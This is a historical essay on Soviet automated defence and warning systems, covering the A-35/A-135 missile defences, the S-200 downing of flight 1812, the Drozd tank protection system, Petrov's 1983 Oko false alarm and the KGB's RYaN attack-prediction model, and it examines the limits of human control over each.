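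On 4 March 1961 the team tried again, this time against the warhead of an R-12. Ostapenko remembered a discouraging start, with a ban on radio emissions and then a computer failure. Finally the display board showed the launch, the detonation and the destruction of the warhead, and film from the tracking cameras and fragments on the ground confirmed the destruction. In popular retellings, the staff restarted the computer's program while the warhead was in flight. That is plausible given the computer failure, but Ostapenko's account does not confirm it, because he does not say when the computer failed or how the staff got it running again.

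The United States did not destroy a ballistic missile warhead without a nuclear explosion until June 1984. According to Ostapenko, System A worked without a failure after March 1961, in 11 launches against warheads and 18 with other aims. Ostapenko ran the tests, and even if his figures are right, they come from trials in which the engineers had arranged the target and knew when to expect it. The computer had to hit an incoming object without having to work out whether it was an enemy missile.

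### The A-35 and A-135 around Moscow

Kisunko's team had meanwhile started on the A-35, a working defence for Moscow. The designers chose nuclear interceptors. Ostapenko told Malashevich that this made guidance easier, because a nuclear explosion destroys a warhead from further away than fragments can, so one guidance radar could replace three. The finished system had 29 computers, and its firing complexes lay around the city within a circle more than 80 km in radius.

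Radars on the edge of the country, which NATO called Hen House, detected incoming missiles first. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, thinks the earliest ones, in service by 1970, existed mainly to alert the Moscow defence. Radars of this kind later served as a check on the warning satellites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*, a huge radar nearer the city, known in the West as Dog House, tracked targets at long range and managed the battle. The firing complexes then took over. Each had one radar for the target, two for the interceptors, and eight interceptor missiles.

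All of that equipment was there to stop one missile. Podvig's chapter for the Carnegie Endowment describes four launch sites with two complexes each, or 64 interceptors for eight attacking missiles. Ostapenko also remembered the requirement as an attack by eight missiles. By the end of 1965 the United States already had 800 Minuteman missiles.

American missiles also began to carry decoys and several warheads each, which planners had not foreseen when they set the original requirement. In 1967 a Soviet commission reviewed the proposals for larger defences and found that the main flaw in all of them was that they could not tell a warhead from a decoy. An automatic defence with this flaw can follow its program perfectly and still use up its interceptors on decoy balloons.

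The Soviet military did not expect much of the upgraded version, the A-35M. Podvig (2012), in *Very modest expectations*, translates a 1985 memo from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the Party adviser who had worried about the Pershing II. According to the memo, the A-35M could stop one ballistic missile, and only from some directions, or up to six Pershing IIs. Podvig takes "one missile" to mean one warhead. Ostapenko recalled that a 1975 decree set a slightly more ambitious task, which was to stop one missile with a payload of several objects.

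Ostapenko blamed officials more than physics for this. He had been chief designer of Argun, a firing complex meant to automate everything from detecting targets to destroying them. With the computer designed for it, Argun could have tracked 100 objects at once. The ministry cancelled that computer, and with an older model Argun could track 13. Ostapenko told Malashevich that destroying the project was a crime against the state. He was defending his own work, and Podvig's account gives more weight to the unsolved problem of decoys. Even if Argun had been able to track 100 objects, it would still have needed to tell which of them was the warhead.

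The A-135 replaced the A-35. Its main radar, the Don-2N, covers all directions, tracks targets and guides interceptors. Air Recognition's *Moscow missile defense undergoes upgrade* lists the parts of the test version: a radar, a command post with an Elbrus computer, the launchers and a data link between them. The full system around Moscow had 32 long-range and 68 short-range interceptors. Planners expected it to stop one or two modern intercontinental missiles. When the test version performed poorly between March and October 1987, the Defence Ministry refused to accept the system and sent it back to industry. It did not begin combat duty until 1995.

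### What the officers decided, and the cost of a false target

In the opening chapter of the Carnegie Endowment volume, the military analyst Mikhail Khodarenok writes that once a missile defence enters its combat cycle, it operates only automatically and the national leadership cannot intervene. He is describing missile defence in general, and this does not show who in Moscow had the authority to start the cycle, which matters more for judging how much control people had.

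An officer would have little time to intervene anyway. DefenceTalk's *How quickly Moscow's defences can thwart missile attack* quotes Grabchuk, a Russian missile defence commander, who said the system selects targets at a range of several thousand kilometres. It keeps separating warheads from dummies and refining their paths, then launches interceptors and guides them to the meeting point. He said the battle can last less than a minute. An officer could follow it on a screen, but people made the useful decisions earlier, when engineers wrote the rules for recognising a warhead and commanders brought the system to readiness.

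Those earlier decisions carried more risk once the interceptors were nuclear. A V-1000 with a fragmentation charge that went after a false target only dropped debris on the steppe, but an A-35 or A-135 interceptor that did so would cause a nuclear explosion over Soviet territory. Once the A-135's long-range interceptors had left service, the remaining ones could reach no more than a few dozen kilometres in distance and altitude, according to Khodarenok, so they would have exploded close to Moscow. Western estimates put the A-35 interceptor's warhead in the megaton range.

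The explosion could also interfere with the defence itself. In 1961 and 1962, Soviet engineers used System A to study how high-altitude nuclear explosions affected radars and communications, because an interceptor that disturbed the radars would make the next target harder to identify. In a crisis, officers elsewhere might have mistaken the flash over Moscow for the start of an attack.

The A-135 seems to have a crude but effective safeguard. Podvig (2017), in *Missile defense in Russia*, reports that crews normally keep the interceptors without their nuclear warheads. On an ordinary day, then, no computer error can set off a nuclear explosion over Moscow, because people first have to drive the warheads to the launchers. The warheads would probably come from a store about 80 km south-west of Moscow in what Russian planners call a "threatening period". Podvig sees this as a sign that the military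 has little confidence in the system, since it would be unarmed in a surprise attack. It is unclear whether the Soviet Union also stored the A-35's warheads separately.

### The S-200 and flight 1812

The S-200 entered Soviet service in 1967 to shoot down bombers and reconnaissance aircraft at long range. It was less automatic than missile defence. Officers chose a target on radar, pointed a second radar at it, and gave the order to fire. The second radar lit up the target with a continuous beam, and the missile homed on the reflection. The S-200 was a semi-autonomous weapon because officers chose the target and the missile then steered itself towards it.

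One advantage over the P-15 was that the crew could in principle spoil the attack by switching off the beam, which the missile needed all the way to the target. But they would do that only if they knew that the reflection was now coming from something other than the intended target.

On 4 October 2001 a Siberia Airlines Tu-154, flight 1812 from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, exploded over the Black Sea at an altitude of about 11 km. All 78 people aboard died. At the time, Ukrainian forces were holding an air-defence exercise at Cape Opuk in Crimea, where they fired S-300 and S-200 missiles at target drones. The airliner was about 250 km from the launch site, near the limit of the S-200's range and far beyond the drone. (Published positions for the crash differ by tens of kilometres, so this distance is approximate.)

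The most widely accepted explanation is that an S-300 missile destroyed the drone before the S-200 reached it. Having lost its target, the S-200 flew on, and its seeker picked up the reflection from the airliner, which lay in roughly the same direction. A continuous beam of this kind is good at measuring an object's direction and speed, but finding its distance takes extra modulation of the signal. A jet-powered drone a few tens of kilometres away and an airliner 250 km away can therefore look more alike on the equipment than their distances would suggest. The missile needed three or four minutes to fly that far, and the crew apparently did not realise during that time that anything was wrong.

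American officials said on the day of the crash that a Ukrainian missile had probably hit the aircraft. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry denied it, arguing that neither the direction nor the range of its missiles matched the place where the airliner exploded. Vladimir Putin also said at first that the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the air route. But Russian investigators found holes in the wreckage and steel pellets of the kind an S-200 warhead scatters, and within about a week their commission attributed the crash to the missile. Ukrainian officials then conceded that this was the likely cause, and the defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, lost his post.

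The dispute over responsibility lasted another decade. Ukraine paid the families $200,000 per victim, about $15 million in all, under agreements with Israel and Russia in which it did not admit legal liability. When the airline sued for its own losses, Ukrainian courts rejected the claim, relying on a Ukrainian forensic study that disputed the missile explanation. But the courts were judging a claim against their own state, and the pellets and the timing are hard to explain if the study is right. An S-200 very probably destroyed the aircraft. It is much less clear how to divide the blame among the crew, the officers who planned the exercise and the designers of the missile.

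The planners seem the most open to blame. The crew had fired at a real drone, and nobody had chosen the airliner as a target, whereas in 1983 a Soviet pilot deliberately fired on Korean Air Lines flight 007. But anyone who fires a missile with a range of 250 km over open sea needs either to keep the area clear for that distance or to have a reliable way to destroy the missile once its target is gone. The planners had closed some airspace for the exercise but left the airliner's route open. Ukraine reportedly stopped live firings of its larger air-defence missiles for about seven years afterwards.

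### Drozd

The 1985 memo in Kataev's papers also mentions Sambo, a planned defence for missile silos. It would apparently have fired a mass of metal rods at a warhead in the last moments of its fall. Podvig notes in *Very modest expectations* that Sambo disappears from the documents in 1986. A similar defence had already gone into service on tanks, against much slower projectiles.

Drozd (Russian for "thrush") was the first active protection system for tanks to enter service. It shot at incoming projectiles before they hit the tank. Soviet engineers developed it in the late 1970s, and the naval infantry used it on about 250 old T-55 tanks from the early 1980s. Small radars on the turret detected approaching objects at up to about 300 metres, and the electronics measured their speed. If an object was travelling at between 70 and 700 metres a second and was on course to hit the tank, Drozd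 fired one of its eight short-range rockets, which burst about seven metres from the tank and sprayed the projectile with fragments.

A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres a second hits a tank 300 metres away in one second, too soon for any crew member to approve or stop Drozd's defensive shot. Drozd was therefore an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, although its decisions were simple enough for a filter circuit to make.

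The system identified a target mainly by checking that its speed fell between the two limits. The lower limit excluded birds, vehicles and flying debris. The upper limit excluded the solid darts that tanks fire at each other, which travel at about 1,500 metres a second and which a burst of fragments would hardly have affected. Speed alone would not exclude every bullet, since a Kalashnikov round drops below 700 metres a second soon after it leaves the barrel, but the small size of a bullet's echo presumably helped. Nor can speed be used to determine who fired a projectile, though this hardly matters to a tank crew about to be hit.

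Drozd protected only a forward arc, about 60 to 80 degrees wide depending on the account. The crew could move this arc by turning the turret, but the sides and rear stayed open to attack. Its reported success rate against rocket-propelled grenades in Afghanistan is about 80 per cent, but this figure usually appears without the number of attacks. If there were only ten attacks, eight successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. It is also unclear whether the count includes grenades that came from outside the arc.

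Drozd's greatest danger was to soldiers on its own side. Infantry often walk close to tanks, partly to protect them from men with rocket launchers, and Drozd's fragments could kill anyone in front of the turret. Its radar could not detect a person standing there. The commander could switch the system off when soldiers were near, but the tank would then lose its protection when an ambush was most likely. If he left it on, it might fire while a soldier was in front of the tank, and in a street or a landing zone soldiers could move there within seconds. This danger is one of the usual explanations for why the army never adopted Drozd widely.

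### Limits of place, time and target type

| System | Place | Time | Target type | Last human decision before it fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | A few dozen kilometres around its launch sites near Moscow, with the short-range interceptors | A battle of perhaps a minute, on alert for years | Objects on a ballistic path, with decoys hard to exclude | Starting the combat cycle, after crews had fitted the warheads |
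| S-200 | Wherever its radar beam pointed, out to about 250 km | A flight of up to several minutes | Any radar reflection that the seeker accepted | Choosing the target and ordering the launch |
| Drozd | A few metres in front of the turret | About a second per shot, for as long as the crew left it on | Objects approaching at 70 to 700 metres a second | Switching it on |

The usual worry about automatic weapons, that the machine will choose the wrong target, is a poor guide to how dangerous these systems were. By that standard Drozd was the most dangerous, since it chose targets automatically, but it could hardly have harmed anyone a few hundred metres away. The S-200 would count as the safest, since a person had chosen every target it was fired at. But that choice protected nobody once the drone was gone, because nothing restricted the missile to that drone.

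Target type is the hardest of the three limits to get right, because designers have to define it by something a sensor can measure, such as speed or the shape of a path, and that measurement may not match the category they care about. A decoy follows the same path through space as a warhead, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries classified friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down. A limit on place is much easier to check, because an officer can look at a chart the day before and see whether an air route crosses the danger area.

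Tight limits do not protect the people inside them, such as infantry beside a T-55, or reduce the damage done by a single mistake. The A-135 had narrower limits of place and target type than the S-200, but one false engagement with a nuclear interceptor could have done far more harm than the loss of an airliner. For that reason, keeping the A-135's warheads away from its launchers was probably a better safeguard than any refinement in its software. A similarly simple measure, a timer set to destroy the missile shortly after it should have reached the drone, might have saved flight 1812. The missile was in the air for minutes, and the timer would not have needed to recognise an airliner.

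## The Oko satellites and the false alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's first missile-warning satellites were named Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". They carried no weapons, so their errors could only cause false reports, unlike the error that destroyed flight 1812. How dangerous a false report would be depended on what people would do when they received it, and specialists still disagree about how dangerous one from Oko was. The disagreement matters because one night in September 1983, Oko's computers reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

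### Looking along the edge of the Earth

A rising missile's exhaust glows strongly in infrared light, but clouds, snow and water also reflect infrared light from the sun. American warning satellites look down on the Earth and remove most of this background on board. The first Soviet satellites avoided it by looking at the missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile stood out against black space.

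Podvig describes the orbit that made this possible as a long ellipse, about 600 km above the Earth at its lowest point and 39,700 km at its highest, which a satellite completed in just under 12 hours. The satellite moved slowly near the highest point, which lay over northern Europe once a day. From there, the American missile fields were close to the edge of the visible Earth. Seen from a missile when its engine burned out, the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon. If the satellite had been any higher, the missile would have appeared against the Earth instead of space.

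Each satellite kept a suitable angle for about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four. The full design had nine, mainly so that several could watch the same fields at once and the sun would be unlikely to blind them all. (Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, put the top of the orbit at roughly 32,000 km and the bottom at 1,200 km. But a satellite in that orbit would need less than ten hours for a circuit, and they also give a period of 12 hours, so the figures in Podvig's later study are better.)

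Forden and colleagues believe that the engineers also chose the infrared wavelength carefully. It was probably 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust shine brightly and the same gases in cold air absorb sunlight. Little of the sunlight reflected from the ground would reach an Oko satellite, because it had to travel a long, slanting path through the air.

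But the air also hid the missile. At the shorter wavelength, a satellite could not detect the missile until it had climbed to 10 or 15 km, and at the longer one, not until 30 or 40 km. The Soviet designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to have fewer false alarms.

Western writers have usually attributed the sideways view to the poor quality of Soviet sensors. Podvig accepts this as part of the explanation but adds practical reasons. A satellite in a fixed position over the Americas would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory. The early satellites also wore out so quickly that putting them in the more expensive fixed orbit made little sense. And the military wanted Oko to detect only missiles launched from American soil. The system could not detect missiles launched from submarines.

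Each satellite had a main telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across, and several smaller telescopes that gave operators a wider view in visible and infrared light. It sent its images straight to Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 km south-west of Moscow. Forden and colleagues estimate that the Soviet satellites transmitted about 15 times as much data as the American ones, because they did little or no processing on board. Computers on the ground then determined whether a bright spot was a missile. According to Podvig, the designers were particularly proud of having assigned this task to computers rather than people.

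### Satellites that blew themselves up

Oko had a poor record before it went on duty. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Some of the losses came from the design. Each satellite carried a self-destruct charge that went off if it lost contact with ground control. By 1983, when engineers removed the charges, 11 of 31 satellites had destroyed themselves this way. Operators can sometimes regain contact with a silent satellite, but this automatic rule destroyed the satellite before they could try.

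Podvig finds that the military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, when no more than two satellites worked at the same time. Until operators moved them east in early 1981, the satellites followed paths about 30 degrees too far west to cover the operational missile fields, and they were probably watching American test launches from California. Seven satellites were working by mid-1982, and Oko formally went on combat duty that year, though it still had spacecraft failures and software problems.

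Podvig's list of launches and lifetimes shows seven working Oko satellites in September 1983, although accounts of the false alarm often mention nine. He dates the first full set of nine to June 1987. Of the two satellites launched earlier in 1983, one had failed in August and the other had never reached its working orbit. With seven, more than one satellite could watch the missile fields at the same time for most of the day, but not all of it.

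### How sunlight could look like a launch

Just after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, with northern Europe in darkness below. It was pointed across the Arctic towards the missile field around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where it was still early afternoon on the 25th. The sun was therefore somewhere ahead of the satellite, beyond the missiles, creating the same kind of glare that a driver sees on a wet road when heading towards a low sun.

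The filter normally prevented glare because the air absorbed reflected sunlight on its way to the satellite. Forden and colleagues suggest that scattered clouds were high above Malmstrom that day. Light from the top of a high cloud crosses much less air than light from the ground, so more would have reached the sensor. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, which weakens it. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted more like mirrors, sending many times more light towards the satellite.

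The sensor would then have recorded a small bright spot over a missile field, at a wavelength that missile exhaust also emits. As the angles shifted, other clouds would have reflected sunlight towards the sensor, which would explain why the system reported one launch and then four more. The designers had chosen the sideways view to keep sunlight out, but on this occasion it made the glare worse.

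Forden and colleagues call this a guess, and the geometry doesn't quite fit. They place the sun on a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom, but in the early afternoon the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon in Montana, and the satellite could only have been about 12 degrees above the opposite horizon. A level mirror would have reflected the light upwards at 40 degrees, missing the satellite. Either the reflecting surfaces must have been tilted by about 14 degrees, or the clouds scattered the light over a wider range of angles than a mirror would.

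The general explanation, that reflected sunlight caused the alarm, is much better supported than the exact alignment. Podvig reports that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflections of the sun properly. In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from another direction. Sunlight could dazzle that satellite too, but rarely at the same time as the others.

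### The night at Serpukhov-15

Nearly everything known about the next half-hour comes from Petrov, who kept silent for ten years. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, revealed the incident in the early 1990s. Petrov then told the story to many journalists, and the details vary from one telling to another, as one would expect from memories that old.

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and software engineer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department that worked on the system's "combat algorithms". He spent most of his time improving the software but regularly worked a 12-hour shift as duty officer, so he knew the system's faults better than most commanders would have. In a 2004 interview published by the Sun Journal, he said he had written the emergency protocol himself. That night he was in charge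 of 80 technicians and 40 officers in a hall the size of a gymnasium.

Soon after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled sitting motionless for a few seconds. He had earlier told an American reporter, quoted in a postscript to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), that the room was in shock for 15 seconds. His staff jumped up and looked towards his desk, and he ordered them over the intercom to sit down and work.

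About a minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, and then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The message on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike". According to Russia Matters, the alerts also went automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues say only that this is possible, inferring it from Petrov's recollection that officers phoned him for information. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether to believe the warning. If the alerts did reach them automatically, he could not have kept it from them.

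The software put each suspected launch through 28 or 29 checks, and the reported launches had passed them all. Petrov found this suspicious because he doubted that a real launch could have produced such a clean result in those conditions. He also knew that the system was new and flawed.

Other specialists at the centre told the duty officer that they could see no missiles. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", but Podvig's description of the satellites includes telescopes but no radar, so they were probably watching the pictures from the smaller telescopes. Under the protocol, their opinion was only supporting evidence, and the duty officer had to base his decision on the computer's output.

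Ground radars had detected nothing, as Physics Today and Russia Matters add, but this cannot have given Petrov much reason for his decision. He decided in less than five minutes, and by General Korobushin's timetable radar would not have confirmed even a real attack until about 16 minutes after launch.

The reason Petrov mentioned most often was the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American first strike, so five made no sense to him. The argument is good but not conclusive, because an attacker might first send a few missiles to kill the leaders or blind the radars. Petrov seems to have understood that he could be wrong. He later put the odds at 50-50, and told the Sun Journal that he had not been even close to certain.

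Still, he telephoned army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. (The BBC article first says he didn't report the alarm to his superiors, but later describes this call.) He told TIME that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. That is relevant to a decision made at even odds, although it isn't evidence about whether the missiles were real. If he wrongly called a real attack a false alarm, the radars would still detect it about 11 minutes later, and the leaders would have lost only some of their time. Wrongly confirming a false alarm would have led them to spend those minutes considering a nuclear strike.

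Petrov then waited 23 minutes before he knew that he had been right, according to the BBC, or about 15 minutes, according to the Sun Journal. The longer wait better fits the flight time of a missile from Montana.

Votintsev praised Petrov at first, but investigators then pressed him about why he had not filled in his logbook during the alarm, and he received a reprimand for it. Petrov thought they wanted a scapegoat. He said in 2004 that if he had been rewarded, others would have had to take the blame for the system, probably including its influential designers.

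The investigation found several other faults, and according to the Sun Journal the authorities blamed assembly workers in Moldova and moved the work to Ukraine. Poor assembly may explain some of Oko's many breakdowns, but it is hard to see how it would make the system report five launches with the highest reliability rating. Programmers later changed the software to filter out reflections, which suggests that the engineers knew reflections were the main problem.

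Petrov's decision is a clear example of a person resisting automation bias, since he rejected an alert to which the computer had given its highest rating. He believed his colleagues would have confirmed it. He told the BBC that they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, whereas he was the only one on the team with a civilian education. Nobody can check whether he was right about them, but a safeguard is poor if it depends on having the right person on duty.

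### What Soviet leaders planned to do with a warning

The BBC article states that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear attack in response, and that retaliation would have been almost certain in the climate of 1983. TIME likewise states that Soviet leaders would have fired back while the supposed American missiles were still in the air. Both accounts assume that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning policy and would have acted on satellite data alone.

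Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command and former American missile launch officer, held that the Soviets did have a policy of launch on warning. They copied it from the United States, Blair (2014) writes, and it was prone to accidents. But he describes it as depending on signs of an attack from both satellites and ground radars, so even his account doesn't establish that five spots on a satellite image would have been enough to trigger a launch.

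Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union did not have such a policy in 1983. In his view it relied on ride-out retaliation, partly because geography left too little time for anything else. A warning could have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command preparing the forces to retaliate, but nobody would have launched missiles until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. During the 1980s the military worked towards being able to launch some missiles while others were already under attack, but this would also have meant waiting for the first explosions.

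Podvig's 2002 study contains some of the best evidence for this. The warning system never covered every direction from which missiles could come, and the military required it to detect a massive attack, not isolated launches. If the leaders had intended to fire on the basis of a warning, they would probably have closed the gaps more urgently. But Soviet industry was late with nearly all of this equipment, so the gaps may reflect production delays more than war plans. Podvig's earlier paper, *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), also took a different view, calling the satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability that was important to deterrence in both countries. Having that capability doesn't mean planning to use it, but the change in his view shows that the technical evidence can support more than one reading.

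Korobushin's testimony is the main evidence against Podvig's argument. He told Hines and colleagues that the main objective had been a system that could launch Soviet missiles as soon as it detected an enemy launch, and that he believed they had achieved it. He said that all calculations about what forces to build assumed that Soviet missiles would leave before the American ones landed. He asked why else the country would have spent billions of rubles on such a sophisticated control system. His account of the systems' purpose is hard to dismiss because he had run them. But even in his timetable, commanders waited for radar confirmation.

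Viktor Surikov, the missile engineer who contradicted Korobushin about the Dead Hand, also contradicted him on this point. In September 1993 he told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet position was pre-emption. He said the leaders who really knew the state of the missiles, launchers and communications did not believe they could ride out an attack and respond effectively, if at all. Firing while American missiles were on their way was a much less attractive fallback, because the United States would already have launched its arsenal.

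Surikov and Podvig may not disagree as much as they seem to, since a government can build its forces to survive an attack and still fear that they wouldn't. Podvig describes how planners designed the forces and the procedures for using them, while Surikov describes how little faith some leaders had in the result.

Of these accounts, Surikov's is the most worrying for the night of 26 September. A genuine alarm should have come too late for pre-emption, but this one showed only five missiles, with about a thousand apparently still in their silos. A leader who doubted he could retaliate later might have seen this as his last chance to destroy them. However, Surikov was an engineer at a research institute and had no part in giving launch orders, so his testimony is better evidence of what informed people thought about Soviet equipment than of what the General Staff would have done with an unconfirmed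 warning.

Korobushin and Podvig agree that Soviet commanders would not have fired on a satellite alarm alone, like the one in Petrov's case. Korobushin says they would have waited for radar confirmation, while Podvig says they would have waited for explosions.

### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

The 1972 draft plan for the warning system called for radars as a second layer because they work on different physical principles from the satellites. Sunlight on a cloud over Montana can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it cannot produce the radar echo of a warhead approaching the Soviet Union.

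If the satellites and the radars each produced one convincing false alarm a year, at random, and each alarm lasted 15 minutes, the two would overlap about once in 17,500 years. These rates are invented, and the real ones were surely different, but the calculation shows why checking against a second sensor can prevent more false alarms than any likely improvement to the first.

Checking one sensor against another works only if their errors are independent. A fault in the computer that combines their data could make both appear to report an attack, and in 1979 a training tape caused a similar false alarm in the American warning system. Both sensors must also be able to detect the same threat. Oko could not check a radar warning of submarine-launched missiles because it never detected their launches.

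On 25 January 1995, Russian radars raised the alarm when they detected a research rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. The parts of the rocket above the radar horizon happened to have about the same speed, height and spacing as a Trident submarine missile and its discarded stage. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded the radars just before a larger attack.

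President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Forden and colleagues argue that the satellites, which by then formed a full constellation, showed no launches from the American missile fields. Blinding the radars would have been pointless if no missiles were following. The Russian government has not published the details, so they infer this from the satellites' positions, but it plausibly explains why the alarm ended after about ten minutes. The Cato Institute's summary of a later study by Forden lists four false alerts on the American and Russian sides. Satellites helped leaders dismiss three of them and caused the fourth, Petrov's.

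### If Petrov had passed the warning up

If Petrov had confirmed the attack five minutes after the first siren, his report would have gone through at least three higher command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers there could have asked the same question about five missiles, and whether anyone had seen a launch. But some might have hesitated to overrule a confirmed alert that the computer had given its highest rating. According to the Sun Journal, the country's leaders would have had about 12 minutes to wake up, get to their telephones and decide.

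The General Staff might then have issued the preliminary command. About 16 minutes after the supposed launches, when radars should have begun to detect any real warheads, they would have found none. The alarm would probably have ended there under either Korobushin's procedure or Podvig's.

It could have gone wrong in several ways. The leaders might have broken their own rules, especially in a year when the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise attack and three weeks after a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner. They might have taken the empty radar screens for a sign of sabotage. American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire and raised its own alert, which would have looked to Moscow like confirmation of the original warning. Each seems unlikely, but nobody has the records needed to estimate the probabilities reliably.

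Petrov therefore probably did not prevent a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened, but he very likely prevented a dangerous quarter of an hour. That was still very valuable. If the chance of a launch during those minutes was one in a thousand, and a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, his telephone call saved 100,000 lives on average.

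## RYaN, the KGB computer model for predicting a nuclear attack

The Oko satellites could at best detect an attack about half an hour before it landed. The KGB wanted to learn of one days or weeks earlier, while the other side was still deciding, and satellites were no help with that. Its effort went by the name RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". (Some documents have VRYaN, with the word for "surprise" in front.)

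The name RYaN refers to both a computer model and an intelligence operation. The model, in use from 1979, scored Soviet strength against American strength. In the operation, which began in 1981, officers abroad reported signs that Western governments were preparing a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders were supposed to use the model to judge when the United States might be tempted to attack, and the officers' reports to learn whether it had decided to.

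Most of the evidence about the model comes from one American report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it did not interview Soviet officials and recommended that others do so. Censors have blacked out parts of the report, often where it would identify an informant, so readers of the public version can't tell whether its description of the model rests on one source or several.

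### Scoring the Soviet Union out of 100

KGB specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo later in the decade that it could no longer judge this balance without a computer, because Western technology and US-Soviet relations had become too complicated. The Politburo approved. The model was an early example of decision-support software.

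The model had 40,000 inputs, each with its own weight. The Board did not know what the inputs were, but had heard that they represented the factors Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and military experts. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

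The report gives no formula, but in the simplest kind of weighted index, the computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The KGB's program set the American total at 100 and expressed the Soviet total on the same scale. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and would have liked 70. They put the danger threshold at 40, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Reports based on the model went to the Politburo once a month.

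The only score in the report is 45, for 1984. By the experts' standard, the country was well below the safe level and five points above the threshold. The Board describes the score as a decline but gives no figures for earlier years. It adds that some KGB officers had at first expected technological progress to raise the score.

RYaN's thresholds mattered more than its 40,000 inputs, and they were matters of opinion. Nobody could test whether 40 was the right threshold, because no country had ever launched a first strike on another nuclear power. The analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, although it had been much further ahead in the early 1950s and had not attacked.

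Factors from the Second World War were also a poor guide to nuclear war, where the number of surviving warheads matters more than the size of the labour force. The Board cites American simulations in which the Soviet Union, after a surprise attack, could deliver about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. A Soviet planner would have considered that a disaster, but the resulting 1,500 or so nuclear explosions would be a strong reason not to attack the Soviet Union, whether it scored 45 or 35.

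The Board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. They may have trusted a number presented as scientific more than an analyst's judgement.

### Reporting without believing

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, introduced the operation to KGB officers in two speeches in the spring of 1981. The National Security Archive (2018), an American group that campaigns for the release of secret records, published both speeches from the KGB archive in Ukraine. Andropov told the officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. He set up a special institute and gave it until November to define what officers should look for. Some officers in the field blamed this deadline for the poor quality of what followed.

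In February 1983 Moscow sent its stations in NATO countries a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders were doing. The list for the United States included movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes a later KGB catalogue that added secretaries' arrival times, unusually full car parks, museum closures and the mass slaughter of livestock.

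Some of the tasks were sensible. The National Security Archive points out that watching missile depots and communications lines might have revealed an attack. But blood drives and full car parks are common in peacetime, so reports of them are of little use unless someone knows how often they occur in an ordinary month.

According to the Board, none of the political officers who worked on the operation at the KGB's London station thought a surprise attack was near, and two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. The officers also suspected that the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarming reports to satisfy the demand for them. The station kept sending such reports. In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer send Moscow a report, taken from a British newspaper, on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England.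 It went as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", the station's first in that format for more than three years.

Another officer reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list. Moscow singled out this report for praise. KGB stations did not usually name their sources, so readers at headquarters could not tell when an item came from a newspaper or the BBC. Presumably they also couldn't tell when two stations had picked up the same news story.

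The Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and the reports worried them further. This is a convincing description of how the operation worked, and much of it probably comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. But the best examples date from the spring of 1984, so they cannot explain what Soviet forces did the previous November.

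KGB experts knew that their method was open to manipulation. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a visit by some of them to Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence, which was helping with the operation. They described a new system based on "objective" indicators that would be hard to manipulate. Such a system might have protected the KGB against deception by NATO, but its own officers' reporting habits could still have distorted the picture, even if every report was true.

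### An invented example

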